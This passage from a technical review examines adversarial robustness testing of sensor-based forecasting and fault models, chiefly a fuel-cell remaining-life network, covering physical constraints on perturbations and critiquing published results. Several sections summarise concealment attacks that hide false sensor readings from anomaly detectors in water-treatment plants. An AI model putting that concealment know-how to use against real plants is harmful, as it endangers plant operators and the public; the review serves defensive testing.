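For the stack, this means δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄ + δ₅ − δ_tot = 0. The change in the example gives 5 − (−1) = 6 mV, which violates this constraint. Inequalities work in much the same way, with ≤ in place of =.

Requiring the cell voltages to sum to the total removes little of the attacker's freedom. Five cell voltages and their total over 30 time steps make 180 values, and the sum removes one choice per step, which leaves 150. An attacker could raise every cell by 1 mV and the total by 5 mV. The readings would still satisfy the sum but describe a slightly younger stack, which could delay maintenance.

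*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a physical relation between sensor readings restricts an attacker, although its sensors count pedestrians in Melbourne rather than monitor industrial equipment. Its model estimates the flow along every street and checks that the number of people entering each junction matches the number leaving, apart from those who use doors and stations. When an attacker with full access to the model controlled one counter, this check reduced the worst undetected error they could cause by 54%. When they controlled a third of the counters, the reduction was only 19%.

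Machines usually have more overlapping measurements than a city with counters on about 1% of its streets, so the reductions could be larger. The pattern probably holds for machines too, because a relation between sensors can reveal a false reading only if at least one of those sensors still reads correctly.

A strict relation can also exclude real data. Voltmeters have small errors, so the cell voltages rarely add up to exactly the measured total. The tester should measure the usual disagreement in unaltered records and allow the same amount in altered ones. Faulty sensors can cause larger disagreements in real use, for example when the stack's voltmeter drifts by 6 mV. A tester who wants to know how the model performs with faulty sensors should keep windows with these larger disagreements, but one who is interested in unusual states of the machine should discard them.

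### Learning the relations from plant data

Engineers may not know every relation between the readings in a plant with dozens of sensors. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate these relations from records of normal operation. They look for weights c that make the weighted sum of the readings, x·c, close to zero in every normal record x. For the fuel cell, this could recover the weights 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1 without anyone knowing how the cells are connected.

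They tried this on SWaT, a water-treatment plant, and WADI, a water-distribution plant. On SWaT's test data, the weighted sum averaged 0.010 in normal operation and 0.169 during anomalies. On WADI's, the averages were 0.010 and 0.233. An altered record passes their check if its weighted sum is no higher than the mean in normal operation plus one standard deviation.

If the normal values follow a bell curve, about 16% of genuine records fail that rule. The rule also has no lower limit, so a large negative sum passes. Nishad and colleagues suggest adding several relations together to form c, which lets a violation of one relation cancel a violation of another. Testers can prevent this cancellation and catch large negative values by checking each relation separately against an upper and a lower limit.

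The experiments show how much a constraint changes the results. Nishad and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and met the constraints.

| Attack on individual records | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, ignoring the constraints | 32.8% | 1.0% |
| Their gradient method, using the constraints | 91.2% | 25.6% |
| Evolutionary search, about 9,600 candidates | 89.0% | 3.8% |
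| Evolutionary search, about 200,000 candidates | 90.0% | 28.0% |

The evolutionary search, MoEvA2, is the most relevant to black-box testing because it evolves candidates instead of following gradients. On SWaT it nearly matched the gradient method with 10,000 queries per seed, a third of the number HERO used. On WADI it needed about twenty times as many candidates to catch up with the gradient method, so a query limit that is ample for one plant can be far too small for another.

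Anomaly detectors in control rooms also learn how sensors move together. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied detectors built on an autoencoder, which learns to rebuild normal readings. The detector raises an alarm when the rebuilt readings differ too much from the ones it received. They found that replaying normal readings from a few days earlier to deceive the detector set off more alarms if the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the sensors. The old readings did not fit the live ones, even though every replayed value was genuine and would pass any clamp.

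The researchers then built attacks that respect these learned relations. In one, they trained a second autoencoder on normal traffic and used it to rewrite abnormal readings to look normal, without querying the detector. On WADI, altering 4 of 82 sensors cut the detector's recall, the share of abnormal readings it catches, from 0.68 to 0.12. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes a similar result by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid real attacks on SWaT by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors.

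Erba and colleagues' result suggests that passing such a detector does not show that altered data are physically possible. The data that passed combined 78 true readings from a disturbed plant with four false ones, a mixture that the plant probably could not have produced. The researchers also had to add simple rules by hand. A neural network can give a pump's status as 0.7, so they rounded it to 0 or 1 and noted that the speed must read zero if the pump is off.

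### Rates of change and frequencies

Limits on single readings don't restrict how quickly a reading can change. With ε at 0.03, an attack can raise one reading by 0.03 and lower the next by 0.03, which adds a jump of 0.06 between them. Cooling water stores too much heat for its temperature to zigzag like that from second to second. Testers can prevent such jumps by requiring

|x̃_t^i − x̃_{t−1}^i| ≤ d_i,

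where d_i is the largest step that variable i takes in normal records, perhaps with a small margin.

Smoothing makes sudden jumps even less plausible. Hu and colleagues smoothed the fuel-cell data with a moving average before giving them to the model. A moving average over w readings changes by (x_t − x_{t−w})/w at each step, because it drops the oldest reading and adds a new one. If w is 10, adding a jump of 0.06 to the smoothed series requires the changes to x_t and x_{t−w} to differ by 0.6, or twenty times ε. The safest approach is to alter the raw readings and run them through the plant's own cleaning, smoothing and rescaling before each query.

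A sensor's response time also limits how fast its readings can change. A thermometer that takes a minute to respond cannot record a ripple that lasts a second. The tester can use a Fourier transform to remove the frequencies in the change that are too high for the sensor to follow. Vibration sensors do record fast oscillations, but the peaks in their spectrum have to fit the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions. FITA exploits this by moving the spectrum towards that of another fault.

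A change to sensor data can be hard to see but physically impossible. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (2025) compares altering one point in a series to altering a whole line of an image, because both stand out. Its method changes short, informative stretches and uses a frequency transform to remove low-frequency components. An engineer might not notice the remaining fast ripples on a plot of cooling-water temperature, but a slow thermometer could not have produced them.

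### One value for each reading

Because consecutive windows overlap, a model with a 30-step window receives each reading up to 30 times. An attack that treats every window separately can give that reading 30 different values, although the plant's database holds only one. For an engine with 200 cycles and 14 sensors, attacking all 171 windows separately means making 71,820 changes to a record of only 2,800 readings.

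Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, require a single change for each reading, shared by every window that contains it. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Add the current changes to the whole series and cut it into windows.
2. Calculate the gradient of the forecast error for each window.
3. For each reading, add up its gradients from all the windows that contain it.
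4. Move the reading a small step in the direction of that sum, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and cut the change back to its limit.

If raising a reading increases the error in each of 20 windows and reduces it by the same amount in each of 10 others, raising it increases the total error. Each round takes one gradient calculation per window, the same as an ordinary iterative attack.

Requiring one value per reading makes attacks much weaker. The researchers tested forecasting models on electricity and road-traffic data, with windows of 96 readings and changes of up to 10%. To make the older methods meet the one-value requirement, they picked one of the conflicting values at random for each reading. The table gives the increase in mean squared error for TimesNet, a convolutional network, on the traffic data when the attacker had full access.

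| Attack | Separate changes for each window | One change per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| ADJM, which chooses whether to push each forecast up or down | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| Su and colleagues' method | not applicable | 15.5% |

Summing the gradients works far better than picking a value at random, but the increase is only about a seventh of that from the strongest unrestricted attack. A robustness test that alters each window separately could overstate the danger from false sensor readings by a similar factor, although none of these data come from failing machines.

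When Su and colleagues applied changes made for TimesNet to three other models, the restriction did not weaken the attack. Their method raised the error by 0.87% on average, compared with 0.17% for the best unrestricted attack. This may be because changes that have to work in many windows rely less on features specific to one model. But both increases are tiny, and one of the three models forecast slightly better after the attack.

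The 10% limit would need adjusting for machines because it is a percentage of the reading. Ten per cent of 70 °C is 7 degrees, but the same temperature is 343 kelvin, and ten per cent of that is 34 degrees. A limit in standard deviations doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is.

A black-box tester can also enforce one value per reading across overlapping windows, but this takes many queries. Altering a stretch of 30 readings affects 59 windows, so fully scoring one candidate takes 59 queries. A HERO search with 30,000 candidates would need about 1.8 million. Scoring only every sixth window would reduce that to about 300,000 and still penalise changes that help in one window and hurt in the next.

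*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) tested a shared change on signals from real equipment. The classifier helps align a crystal that steers stray particles out of an accelerator's beam. A single change to one stretch of the beam-loss signals, limited at every time step and in every channel, flipped the classification as the window moved across that stretch. This proof of concept used one recording, so it shows that such changes exist but not how common they are.

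An intruder may be unable to make even a consistent change in real time. Su and colleagues calculate all the changes together, so the change to a reading depends on later readings that the intruder would not yet have seen. Limits on values also cannot exclude attacks like the one in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, which changes only the arrival times of network messages. A model could then receive a current temperature alongside an old pressure, both genuine.

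### Limiting which readings can change

An intruder may control only one sensor, or act only some of the time. Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, study the first case by letting the attacker change a single variable. They tested fault classifiers on the Tennessee Eastman chemical process and on a set of steel-plate faults. On the chemical process, their attack succeeded almost as often as the most effective gradient attack on all the variables, and on the steel plates it succeeded more often.

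If many small changes have to add up, it is surprising that an attack on one variable can match an attack on all of them. In the linear model with 420 equal weights, changing one sensor by 0.03 at all 30 time steps moves the estimate by 0.9 cycles, while changing all 14 sensors by that amount moves it by 12.6. One sensor would have to change by 0.42 to have the same effect. A one-variable attack can therefore match a full attack only if it makes larger changes or if the model depends heavily on a few variables, so the success rate means little without the size of the change.

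Zhuo and colleagues call their attack black-box, but they choose which variable to alter using a Jacobian matrix, which holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input. A tester who sees only the model's numerical outputs would have to estimate this matrix by finite differences, which takes 53 queries per record for the 52 measurements of the chemical process.

Changing only one variable can also make the data less plausible. If an intruder raises the reported stack voltage by 5 mV but leaves the cell readings unchanged, the stack reading exceeds their sum by 5 mV. A consistent change must alter at least two readings, either one cell and the total by the same amount or two cells by equal and opposite amounts. The number of altered sensors is a good guide to how much access an intruder needs, but not to whether the readings agree.

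*INTARG* attacks fewer than 10% of time steps. The attacker has full access to a model that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead, but stores only recent data. At each step, the method calculates a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a set probability, and attacks if the interval is wider than about 90% of recent ones. The paper reports up to 2.42 times the forecast error of an attack that does not select which time steps to attack.

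That figure compares the attack with another attack, not with unaltered data, and counts the error only at the attacked steps. The selection rule also inflates it. *INTARG* treats a wide interval as a sign that the model is confident, but it normally means the model is uncertain. Many of the chosen moments are peaks in demand, when forecasts are probably worse even without an attack. The result tables don't give the model's ordinary error at those moments, so it is unclear how much of the 2.42 comes from the altered data.

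An intruder who alters every tenth reading can affect every prediction, because each 30-step window contains three altered readings. A tester could instead change the whole window at the chosen steps and leave the next window clean, but then the same reading would have different values in the two overlapping windows.

### Clamping, projection, penalties and simulation

There are four main ways to enforce these constraints, and each can exclude valid inputs or let impossible ones through.

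| Method | How it works | Valid inputs it can miss | Impossible inputs it can admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | Move each value back inside its own limits | Readings more extreme than any on record | Contradictory readings that are each in range |
| Projection | Move the window to the nearest one that satisfies the relations | Contradictions caused by a faulty sensor | Windows that break a relation nobody has written down |
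| Penalties | Lower a candidate's score for each violation | Windows that the search can reach only by passing through invalid ones | Small violations that gain a large error |
| Simulation | Change the operating conditions and calculate every reading | Conditions and sensor faults that the simulator leaves out | States that exist only because of errors in the simulator |

For a single relation with coefficients a, projection replaces the change δ with

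δ′ = δ − (a·δ / ‖a‖²) a.

In the fuel-cell example, a is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1) and ‖a‖² is 6. If the attack raises only the total by 6 mV, a·δ is −6. Projection then raises each of the five cell readings by 1 mV and reduces the increase in the total to 5 mV, so the total again equals the sum of the cells. In the earlier example, where the attack raises each cell by 1 mV and lowers the total by 1 mV, projection restores the original readings.

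Clamping the readings after projection can make them inconsistent again. Suppose no cell may rise by more than 0.5 mV. Clamping the five projected cells reduces their combined rise to 2.5 mV, but the total is still up by 5 mV. Repeating projection and clamping gradually brings the total down to 2.5 mV above its original value, where both constraints hold. *ConAML* avoids part of the problem by altering only some readings directly and calculating the others from them. In this example, the tester would choose the five cell voltages and compute the total.

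Converting units can make corrected data physically impossible again. *GenAI-FDIA* (2026), a study of false data in power grids, projects its generated data so that the power flows balance. If it projects standardised data, converting back to physical units adds the training averages and upsets the balance, so it projects the data in physical units instead.

The same mistake is possible with the stack. Suppose one standard deviation is 10 mV for each cell and 45 mV for the total. Raising all five cells by 0.03 standard deviations adds 1.5 mV to their sum. If the tester adds up the five rescaled changes and raises the total by 0.15 standard deviations, the reported stack voltage rises by 6.75 mV instead. HERO clamps rescaled values, so anyone who adds a voltage check to it should first convert the readings back to their original units.

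Penalties are easier to add to a black-box search because they only change the score. Suppose a candidate window gains 0.2 points in HERO's score by violating the voltage-sum constraint by 6 mV. A penalty of 0.02 points per millivolt subtracts only 0.12, so the impossible window still scores higher than it would if it met the constraint. Raising the penalty to 0.05 subtracts 0.30, which is enough to make it score lower. The right weight depends on the model and the seed, and the tester seldom knows it in advance.

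Nishad and colleagues adjust the weight during the search with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard method for constrained optimisation. If v is the size of a violation, the search pays

λv + ½ρv².

After each round, λ grows by ρv. If the violation persists, the method also multiplies ρ by a factor greater than 1 at set intervals, up to a cap. Because λ keeps growing, ρ can stay moderate, which helps avoid the instability that very large penalties cause in the search. The constraints can take almost any smooth form, including ratios between sensors. Small violations can remain, so Nishad and colleagues choose the final result only from attacks that meet every constraint.

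Testers can also reject invalid candidates. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) stops its gradient attack when a detection statistic exceeds a threshold. The tester should keep the last window below the threshold, since the newest one is already above it. In a black-box search, checking candidates before submitting them saves queries. Rejection works well for limits on ranges and rates of change, but it is impractical when readings must add up to an exact total, because a random change almost never meets that requirement.

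With a simulator, the tester varies physical conditions such as the load, the outside temperature or the amount of wear, and the simulator calculates all the sensor values together. The search then covers perhaps ten physical quantities instead of 420 separate values, so it should need fewer queries. One of Erba and colleagues' data sets came from a simulator of a water network's hydraulics, which produced readings for 43 sensors. However, simulation cannot represent an intruder who types in false numbers, and it will miss harmful changes that fall between the conditions it can produce.

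Simulation also removes the need to assume, as HERO does, that the true remaining life stays the same when the readings change. That assumption is reasonable if only the readings are wrong, but if the changes represent a hotter or more heavily loaded stack, its true remaining life may have changed too, and a shift in the estimate could be correct. A simulator that models wear can run the altered machine until it fails, which gives its new true remaining life.

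## The fuel-cell test: setup, results and gaps

Hu and colleagues combined HERO's seed ranking, rabbit search and clamp in one experiment on a network that forecasts the ageing of a fuel-cell stack. Changing the rescaled inputs by at most 0.03 multiplied the network's typical error by ten. How serious this is depends on what 0.03 equals in volts and degrees, which the paper leaves unclear, and on how much the forecast of remaining life changed, which it does not report.

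### The stack and its records

The records come from the second stack in the 2014 challenge, the one with ripples in its current. The test bench, built for fuel cells of up to 1 kW, logged 127,370 points over 1,020 hours. Hu and colleagues kept one point every six minutes, leaving 10,134, and smoothed these with a moving average. They also removed outliers, selected the variables most relevant to remaining life and rescaled them.

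The stack's voltage fell unevenly, with some sudden drops. Harel lists pauses at 35, 182, 343, 515, 666 and 830 hours, when the engineers measured the stack's condition. According to *A Hybrid Prognostic Method for Proton-Exchange-Membrane Fuel Cell with Decomposition Forecasting Framework*, the voltage rose again after each pause, partly because the water in the cells returned to its earlier distribution.

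Tang and colleagues, who developed the model, trained it on the first 500 hours of data from a stack and tested it on the next 500 hours from the same stack. They chose to split the data there because the voltage fluctuates strongly around that time and earlier researchers had tended to avoid such points.

### The model under test

The model, called the Temporal Scale Transformer or TSTransformer, is a variant of the transformer, a network that relates the parts of its input to one another through "attention". The network calculates three lists of numbers for each part, or token: a query, a key and a value. With Q, K and V standing for all the queries, keys and values, and d for the length of a key,

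attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

The product QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and each token's output is the weighted mixture of all the values.

In an ordinary transformer for time series, each token is a time step, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the window's length. The iTransformer, an earlier design, makes each sensor's whole series a token, so attention compares sensors with one another. The TSTransformer keeps that arrangement and adds small filters that shorten the keys and values to a quarter of their length, then to a sixteenth, and then further in the last stage. Tang and colleagues believe the different lengths help the model learn the long-term trend and the short-term detail together.

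The model forecasts the stack's voltage, and its RUL estimate is the time until that forecast reaches an end-of-life threshold. The percentage error is

E = 100 × (true RUL − forecast RUL) / true RUL,

which is negative for a late forecast. The credit for each forecast is 2^(E/5) if it is late and 2^(−E/20) if it is early. Berghout, Benbouzid and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Deep Representations to a Recurrent Expansion with Multiple Repeats*, trace this rule to the organisers of the 2014 challenge. The final score is the average credit over five thresholds. Applying the rule to the errors that Tang and colleagues list gives these credits:

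| Voltage loss | Threshold | True RUL | Forecast RUL | Error | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3.209 V | 80.2 h | 82.4 h | 2.7% late | 0.69 |
| 4.0% | 3.192 V | 243.9 h | 242.7 h | 0.5% early | 0.98 |
| 4.5% | 3.175 V | 259.1 h | 259.7 h | 0.2% late | 0.97 |
| 5.0% | 3.159 V | 422.8 h | 423.9 h | 0.3% late | 0.96 |
| 5.5% | 3.142 V | 435.7 h | 436.8 h | 0.3% late | 0.97 |

The average is 0.914, the score both papers report. Four of the five errors are late predictions, off by only an hour or two.

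Hu and colleagues compare the TSTransformer with three other networks on unaltered data.

| Model | RUL score | RMSE of the voltage forecast |
|---|---|---|
| TSTransformer | 0.914 | 0.003 |
| iTransformer | 0.888 | 0.008 |
| LSTM | 0.463 | 0.022 |
| Transformer | 0.013 | 0.025 |

The model probably had an easier task than forecasting from the 500-hour mark. An error of one hour in 436 would be remarkable for a forecast made that early, given how abruptly this voltage recovers and drops. Tang and colleagues measured how far the forecast curve lags behind the real one, and found the lag smallest with a window of 32 points, or 3.2 hours. That suggests the model forecasts each stretch from readings taken shortly before it. Forecasts made this way stay close to the real voltage, so they cross each threshold at about the right time. Neither paper includes the obvious baseline of repeating the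 last measured voltage.

### Ten times the error

With ε at 0.03, the attack raised the model's RMSE from 0.0012 to 0.0125. It cut R², the share of the variation in the true values that the forecast explains, from 0.9951 to 0.4843.

These figures agree with each other. If s is the standard deviation of the true values,

R² = 1 − RMSE²/s².

The unexplained share of the variance, 1 − R², rose from 0.0049 to 0.5157, or about 105-fold. This share is proportional to the square of the RMSE, so the RMSE should have risen by a factor of √105, or about 10.3. The reported RMSE rose from 0.0012 to 0.0125, a factor of about 10.4, and rounding accounts for the difference.

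The paper does not give units for the errors, but they are more likely to be in volts than in the model's rescaled units. The same formula gives an s of about 0.017 for both pairs of figures. In volts, that is a standard deviation of 17 mV in the true voltages, which is plausible for part of the test period, and the attack raised the typical error from 1.2 to 12.5 mV. In rescaled units, 0.0125 would be less than half of ε, so the attack would typically have moved the forecast by less than it was allowed to move each input, which would hardly count as fragility. The ordinary transformer's error of 0.025 would also be only about 1 mV, too little to explain a score of 0.013.

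R² also depends on how much the voltage varies in the stretch under test. The smoothed voltage appears to have a standard deviation of 40 mV over the whole record, and against that spread an error of 12.5 mV would give an R² of 0.90. The fall to 0.48 is therefore partly due to the choice of stretch, and the tenfold rise in RMSE is the better summary. The unattacked model's RMSE is 0.0012 in the attack test but 0.003 in the comparison of the four networks, so the attack figures probably cover an easier part of the data. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference or give the number of seeds behind the attack figures.

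### The missing RUL score

The paper reports the attack's effect only as an error in the forecast curve, although maintenance depends on remaining life. Hu and colleagues motivate their test with errors in hours, such as another network's forecast that a stack had 336 hours left when it had 261. That forecast would score about 0.02, but they do not give the corresponding score for the TSTransformer under attack.

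The RMSE does not determine the score. Even without an attack, the two are only loosely related across the four models. The transformer's RMSE is only 14% higher than the LSTM's, but the LSTM's score is about 35 times as high. This is because the stack took 164 hours to go from a 3.5% loss to 4%, and then only 15 hours to reach 4.5%.

Suppose the attack made every forecast 12.5 mV too high. Neighbouring thresholds are 16.6 mV apart, so the forecast would cross each one before the true voltage reached the next. At the 4% threshold, the forecast would be at most 15 hours late, and its credit would be at least 0.42. At the 3.5% threshold, it could be up to 164 hours late, with a credit close to zero. The overall score could be as low as 0.2 or close to 1. If every forecast were 12.5 mV too low instead, the RMSE would be the same, but the errors would all be early, which is less dangerous.

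Hu and colleagues could calculate the score from the forecasts they already have, without another query.

### A table with misplaced labels

Converting ε into physical units requires each sensor's standard deviation. The paper gives these in its table of physical limits, but the table's labels cannot be right. The row for the stack voltage has a mean of 27.4, although a new stack produced 3.325 V. The row for the current has a mean of 1,267, although the bench could supply at most 300 amperes. The table also lists the air leaving the stack at an implausible 3.2 °C.

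The values fit their labels if the stack voltage label moves to the last row and all the other labels move up one row. For the steady test on the same type of stack, Mao (2017) lists a current of 70 amperes, inlet temperatures of 28 °C for hydrogen and 42 °C for air, 50% humidity and inlet pressures of 1,300 millibars. The relabelled means are close to all of these settings. The last column below converts ε = 0.03, assuming that one unit of the rescaled axis is one standard deviation of the smoothed record.

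| Printed label | Mean | Probable variable | ε = 0.03 in physical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack voltage | 27.4 | Hydrogen inlet temperature | 0.06 °C |
| Hydrogen inlet temperature | 45.1 | Air inlet temperature | 0.04 °C |
| Air inlet temperature | 38.7 | Hydrogen outlet temperature | 0.02 °C |
| Hydrogen outlet temperature | 53.7 | Water inlet temperature | 0.002 °C |
| Water inlet temperature | 70.07 | Current | 0.0015 A |
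| Current | 1,267 | Air outlet pressure | 0.06 mbar |
| Air outlet pressure | 52.3 | Air humidity | 0.006 percentage points |
| Air humidity | 51.3 | Air outlet temperature | 0.003 °C |
| Air outlet temperature | 3.214 | Stack voltage | 0.0012 V |

On this reading, the attack could change the stack voltage by at most 1.2 mV, about 0.04% of its value, and the forecast's typical error rose to about ten times that limit. The relabelling and the conversion are inferences, because Hu and colleagues do not fully describe how they rescaled the data.

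The printed limits run from 0.51 to 7.71 in the row labelled air inlet temperature, and from −2.87 to −0.05 in the row that probably holds the stack voltage. Neither range includes zero. If zero were the average of the whole record, some readings would lie on each side of it. The researchers most likely took the average and standard deviation from the first 500 hours and the limits from the next 500, when the voltage was lower.

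The relevant standard deviation is then that of the first 500 hours, which the paper does not give, but the threshold crossings set a minimum for it. During the test period, the voltage fell from at least 3.209 V to 3.142 V or less. This drop of about 67 mV or more must fit within 2.82 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is at least 24 mV and ε is at least 0.7 mV. Both calculations put ε at roughly a millivolt.

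If the mistake is only in the printed table, it doesn't affect the results. If the code used the same incorrect labels, the clamp held each sensor to another sensor's limits. HERO applies those limits last, so they can override ε. For example, an air inlet temperature of −0.1 on the rescaled axis, which would be normal under the corrected labels, would jump to 0.51, about twenty times the change ε allows.

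Hu and colleagues published the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* in July 2025. The University of Liverpool's record of the article lists no correction, and the accepted manuscript deposited there has the same table. Anyone who wants to reuse the limits should recalculate them from the public data.

### From the sensor to the model's input

HERO alters the data at the last stage, after thinning, smoothing and rescaling. A faulty sensor or an intruder on the sensor network would alter the data before these steps, which would then remove many of the patterns that HERO can try.

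Thinning keeps about one reading in thirteen. An intruder who does not know which readings the software keeps would have to alter every reading. Smoothing is a bigger obstacle. The paper does not give the width of its moving average. If it covers ten points, or one hour, a constant offset passes through unchanged and a wave that repeats every two hours shrinks to 64% of its height. A wave that repeats every hour disappears, as does a change that alternates between up and down from one point to the next.

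If HERO used the same 32-point window as Tang and colleagues, its search could choose 32 separate changes for each sensor. Once the readings are averaged over an hour, an intruder could control only about three independent values per sensor in that window. With so few changes to add up, the attack could be much weaker.

The resolution of the instruments also sets a limit. Hu and colleagues' search may change a current of 70 amperes by 1.5 milliamperes, which a meter that reports to the nearest hundredth of an ampere would usually not register.

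A slow change to the voltage, on the other hand, would pass through the smoothing filter and be very hard to notice. The table of limits gives the stack voltage a standard deviation of 42 mV before smoothing and 40 mV after. Variances add when fluctuations are independent, so the filter removed noise of about √(42² − 40²), or 13 mV. Rounding in the table makes this uncertain by several millivolts either way, but the noise is still around ten times ε, so an engineer looking at the raw readings would not see an offset of 1.2 mV.

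It is unknown whether such an offset would also mislead the model. Hu and colleagues could find out by using HERO to choose one offset for each of the nine sensors and adding it to the raw readings. Because the search would involve only nine numbers, it should need far fewer than 30,000 queries.

### The comparison with HDA

Hu and colleagues also compare HERO with HDA on 80 randomly selected samples, plotting each sample's similarity loss and prediction loss. HERO's windows were generally closer to the originals and caused larger errors. The paper gives no averages, spread or success rates for either method, so the comparison is evidence that HERO does better, but doesn't show by how much.

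The cause of the difference in similarity is also unclear. HDA imposes no physical limits, so HERO's clamp alone might account for some of it. Hu and colleagues do not describe how they adapted HDA to sensor data, which requires replacing both its encoder and its measure of image quality. They also do not make clear whether the two methods started from the same seeds. If each method chose its own, the plots reflect differences in both seed selection and search.

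In the timing experiment, HERO was faster than HDA, and the gap in total time grew with the number of test samples. Hu and colleagues present the growing gap as a sign of efficiency, but any constant difference in time per sample would produce it. If one method takes 10 minutes per sample and the other 15, the gap is 5 minutes for one sample and 50 for ten. The ratio of the two times would be more informative.

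### Experiments the paper leaves out

The easiest missing experiment to run is a test with random noise at the same ε. *Prognostics and Health Management in Polymer Electrolyte Fuel Cells* (2025), a review of the field, lists robustness to noise, missing data and sensor faults among the prerequisites for models in safety-critical fuel-cell systems. If random changes of about a millivolt also raised the RMSE to 0.0125, the model would be unfit for ordinary use, and no search would be needed to show it. If the RMSE stayed near 0.0012, the tenfold rise could be attributed to the search. Trying 300 random windows on each of 80 seeds would take 24,000 queries, fewer than one HERO search.

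A white-box attack would show how close HERO came to the worst case. The researchers already used the model's gradients to rank the seeds, so they could have run projected gradient descent from the same seeds. A much larger error from that attack would mean that HERO understates the model's weakness, while a smaller one would suggest that the gradients guide the attack poorly, as they did for the forecasting model TimeMoE.

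An ablation, in which the researchers remove or replace one component at a time, would show which parts of HERO are worth the work of setting them up. Starting HERO's search from random seeds would test the seed ranking, and replacing the rabbit algorithm with a genetic algorithm would test the search. A plant could then leave out any part that made no difference. Leaving out the autoencoder or the gradient scores would save the most setup work.

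Hu and colleagues attacked only the TSTransformer. The iTransformer scored nearly as well on clean data, so an operator would have good reason to prefer it if it proved harder to attack successfully. Testing the LSTM too would help show whether the more accurate models are also more vulnerable.

The test also covers only one fuel-cell stack, although the same data set contains a second. Hu and colleagues plot the sensor readings of both stacks to show how much steadier the first was, but they report no attack on the second. Berghout and colleagues note that in the 2014 challenge, the first stack was meant for training and the second for testing. Anyone can now easily repeat the attack with this split, because Xu (2026), in *Unsupervised domain-adaptive Transformer for remaining useful life prediction*, has published processed records of both stacks and the code. Xu's records have only about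 one point per hour, so a test with six-minute data would have to start from the original files.

Repeating the original experiment exactly is harder because the paper doesn't report the weight α between error and similarity, the threshold between foraging and hiding, the width of the moving average, the window length or the number of seeds.

Hu and colleagues list improved resilience of PHM systems among their contributions, but they never retrain the model on the windows that HERO found. Their experiment therefore gives no evidence that those windows help to repair the model.

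## What a failed test says about risk in operation

Hu and colleagues showed that small input changes can increase a fuel-cell model's error tenfold. An operator who relies on such a model also needs to know how often harmful inputs would occur by chance and whether they would change a maintenance decision. An adversarial search does not measure either, so the inputs it finds may be extremely unlikely in operation, or may occur every week without changing any decision.

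### From failed seeds to a failure rate

Suppose a tester selects 100 seeds for their fragility and finds a harmful input near 80 of them, but the regions around all 100 seeds together account for 2% of operation. The 80% reflects how well the tester chose seeds and searched around them, not the plant's failure rate.

If the regions are equally common, the 80 that failed make up 1.6% of operation. If every input in them caused an error, they would add 1.6 percentage points to the plant's failure rate. They probably add far less, because a region fails the test as soon as the search finds one harmful input in it. If one input in 1,000 is harmful there, these regions add 0.016 × 0.001, or 16 failures per million windows.

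The test gives no information about the other 98% of operation. If the model never fails there, its overall failure rate is the 16 per million, but if it fails on 5% of those inputs, the rate is about 4.9%.

Weighting each region by how often it occurs in operation, as global robustness does, can correct for uneven selection. If a tester draws near-failure windows five times as often as they occur, each should count for a fifth as much. But this works only if every region had some chance of selection. HERO selects only the highest-ranked records, so weighting can't correct for the ones it leaves out. Finding a harmful input in a region also doesn't show what share of the region's inputs are harmful, and weighting can't supply that share. The tester has to measure it by drawing inputs from the region at random.

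The tester can also draw windows at random from the neglected 98%. If the model stays within tolerance on 300 independent windows, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1% of all the windows there, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Consecutive windows are far from independent, so the 300 should come from many machines.

### Building a reliability argument

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will occur. To assess a classifier, they divide the input space into small cells and estimate the error rate in each. As with global robustness, they weight each cell by the probability that an input in operation falls in it. The weighted sum of the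 error rates, λ, is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input.

They tried this on three artificial data sets with only two input values, where they could check every cell.

| Data set | Error on test data | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The estimate is lower than the ordinary test error every time, and almost ten times lower with sparse data. This is probably because many cells contain no labelled records, especially when data are sparse. Dong and colleagues give each empty cell the label that the model predicts most often there, so a cell that the model gets entirely wrong is counted as having no errors.

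The confidence limits also look too narrow. In the main example, the upper limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The paper's formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate. With the printed variance of 0.000004, that gives an upper limit of 0.88%. The published limit fits only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

Sensor windows are harder to assess. Splitting each of a window's 420 values into ten intervals would produce 10⁴²⁰ cells, so the tester can only sample them, as Dong and colleagues do with images. The method also assumes that successive inputs are independent, but overlapping windows are not.

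The failure rate is one part of a safety argument. Engineers list the hazards, draw a fault tree of the events that lead to each one, and work back from the risk they can tolerate to a target for the model. Suppose an engine fails in service only if the model predicts too late and a separate vibration alarm misses the fault. If the model is late for 1 engine in 100 and the alarm misses 1 fault in 50, both happen for 1 engine in 5,000, provided the two errors are independent. If both systems use the same drifting sensor, or an intruder alters the inputs to both, the risk could be as high as 1 in 100.

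### Faults that nobody chose

Most bad sensor data come from ordinary faults. Two recent benchmarks measure how well forecasting models cope with them.

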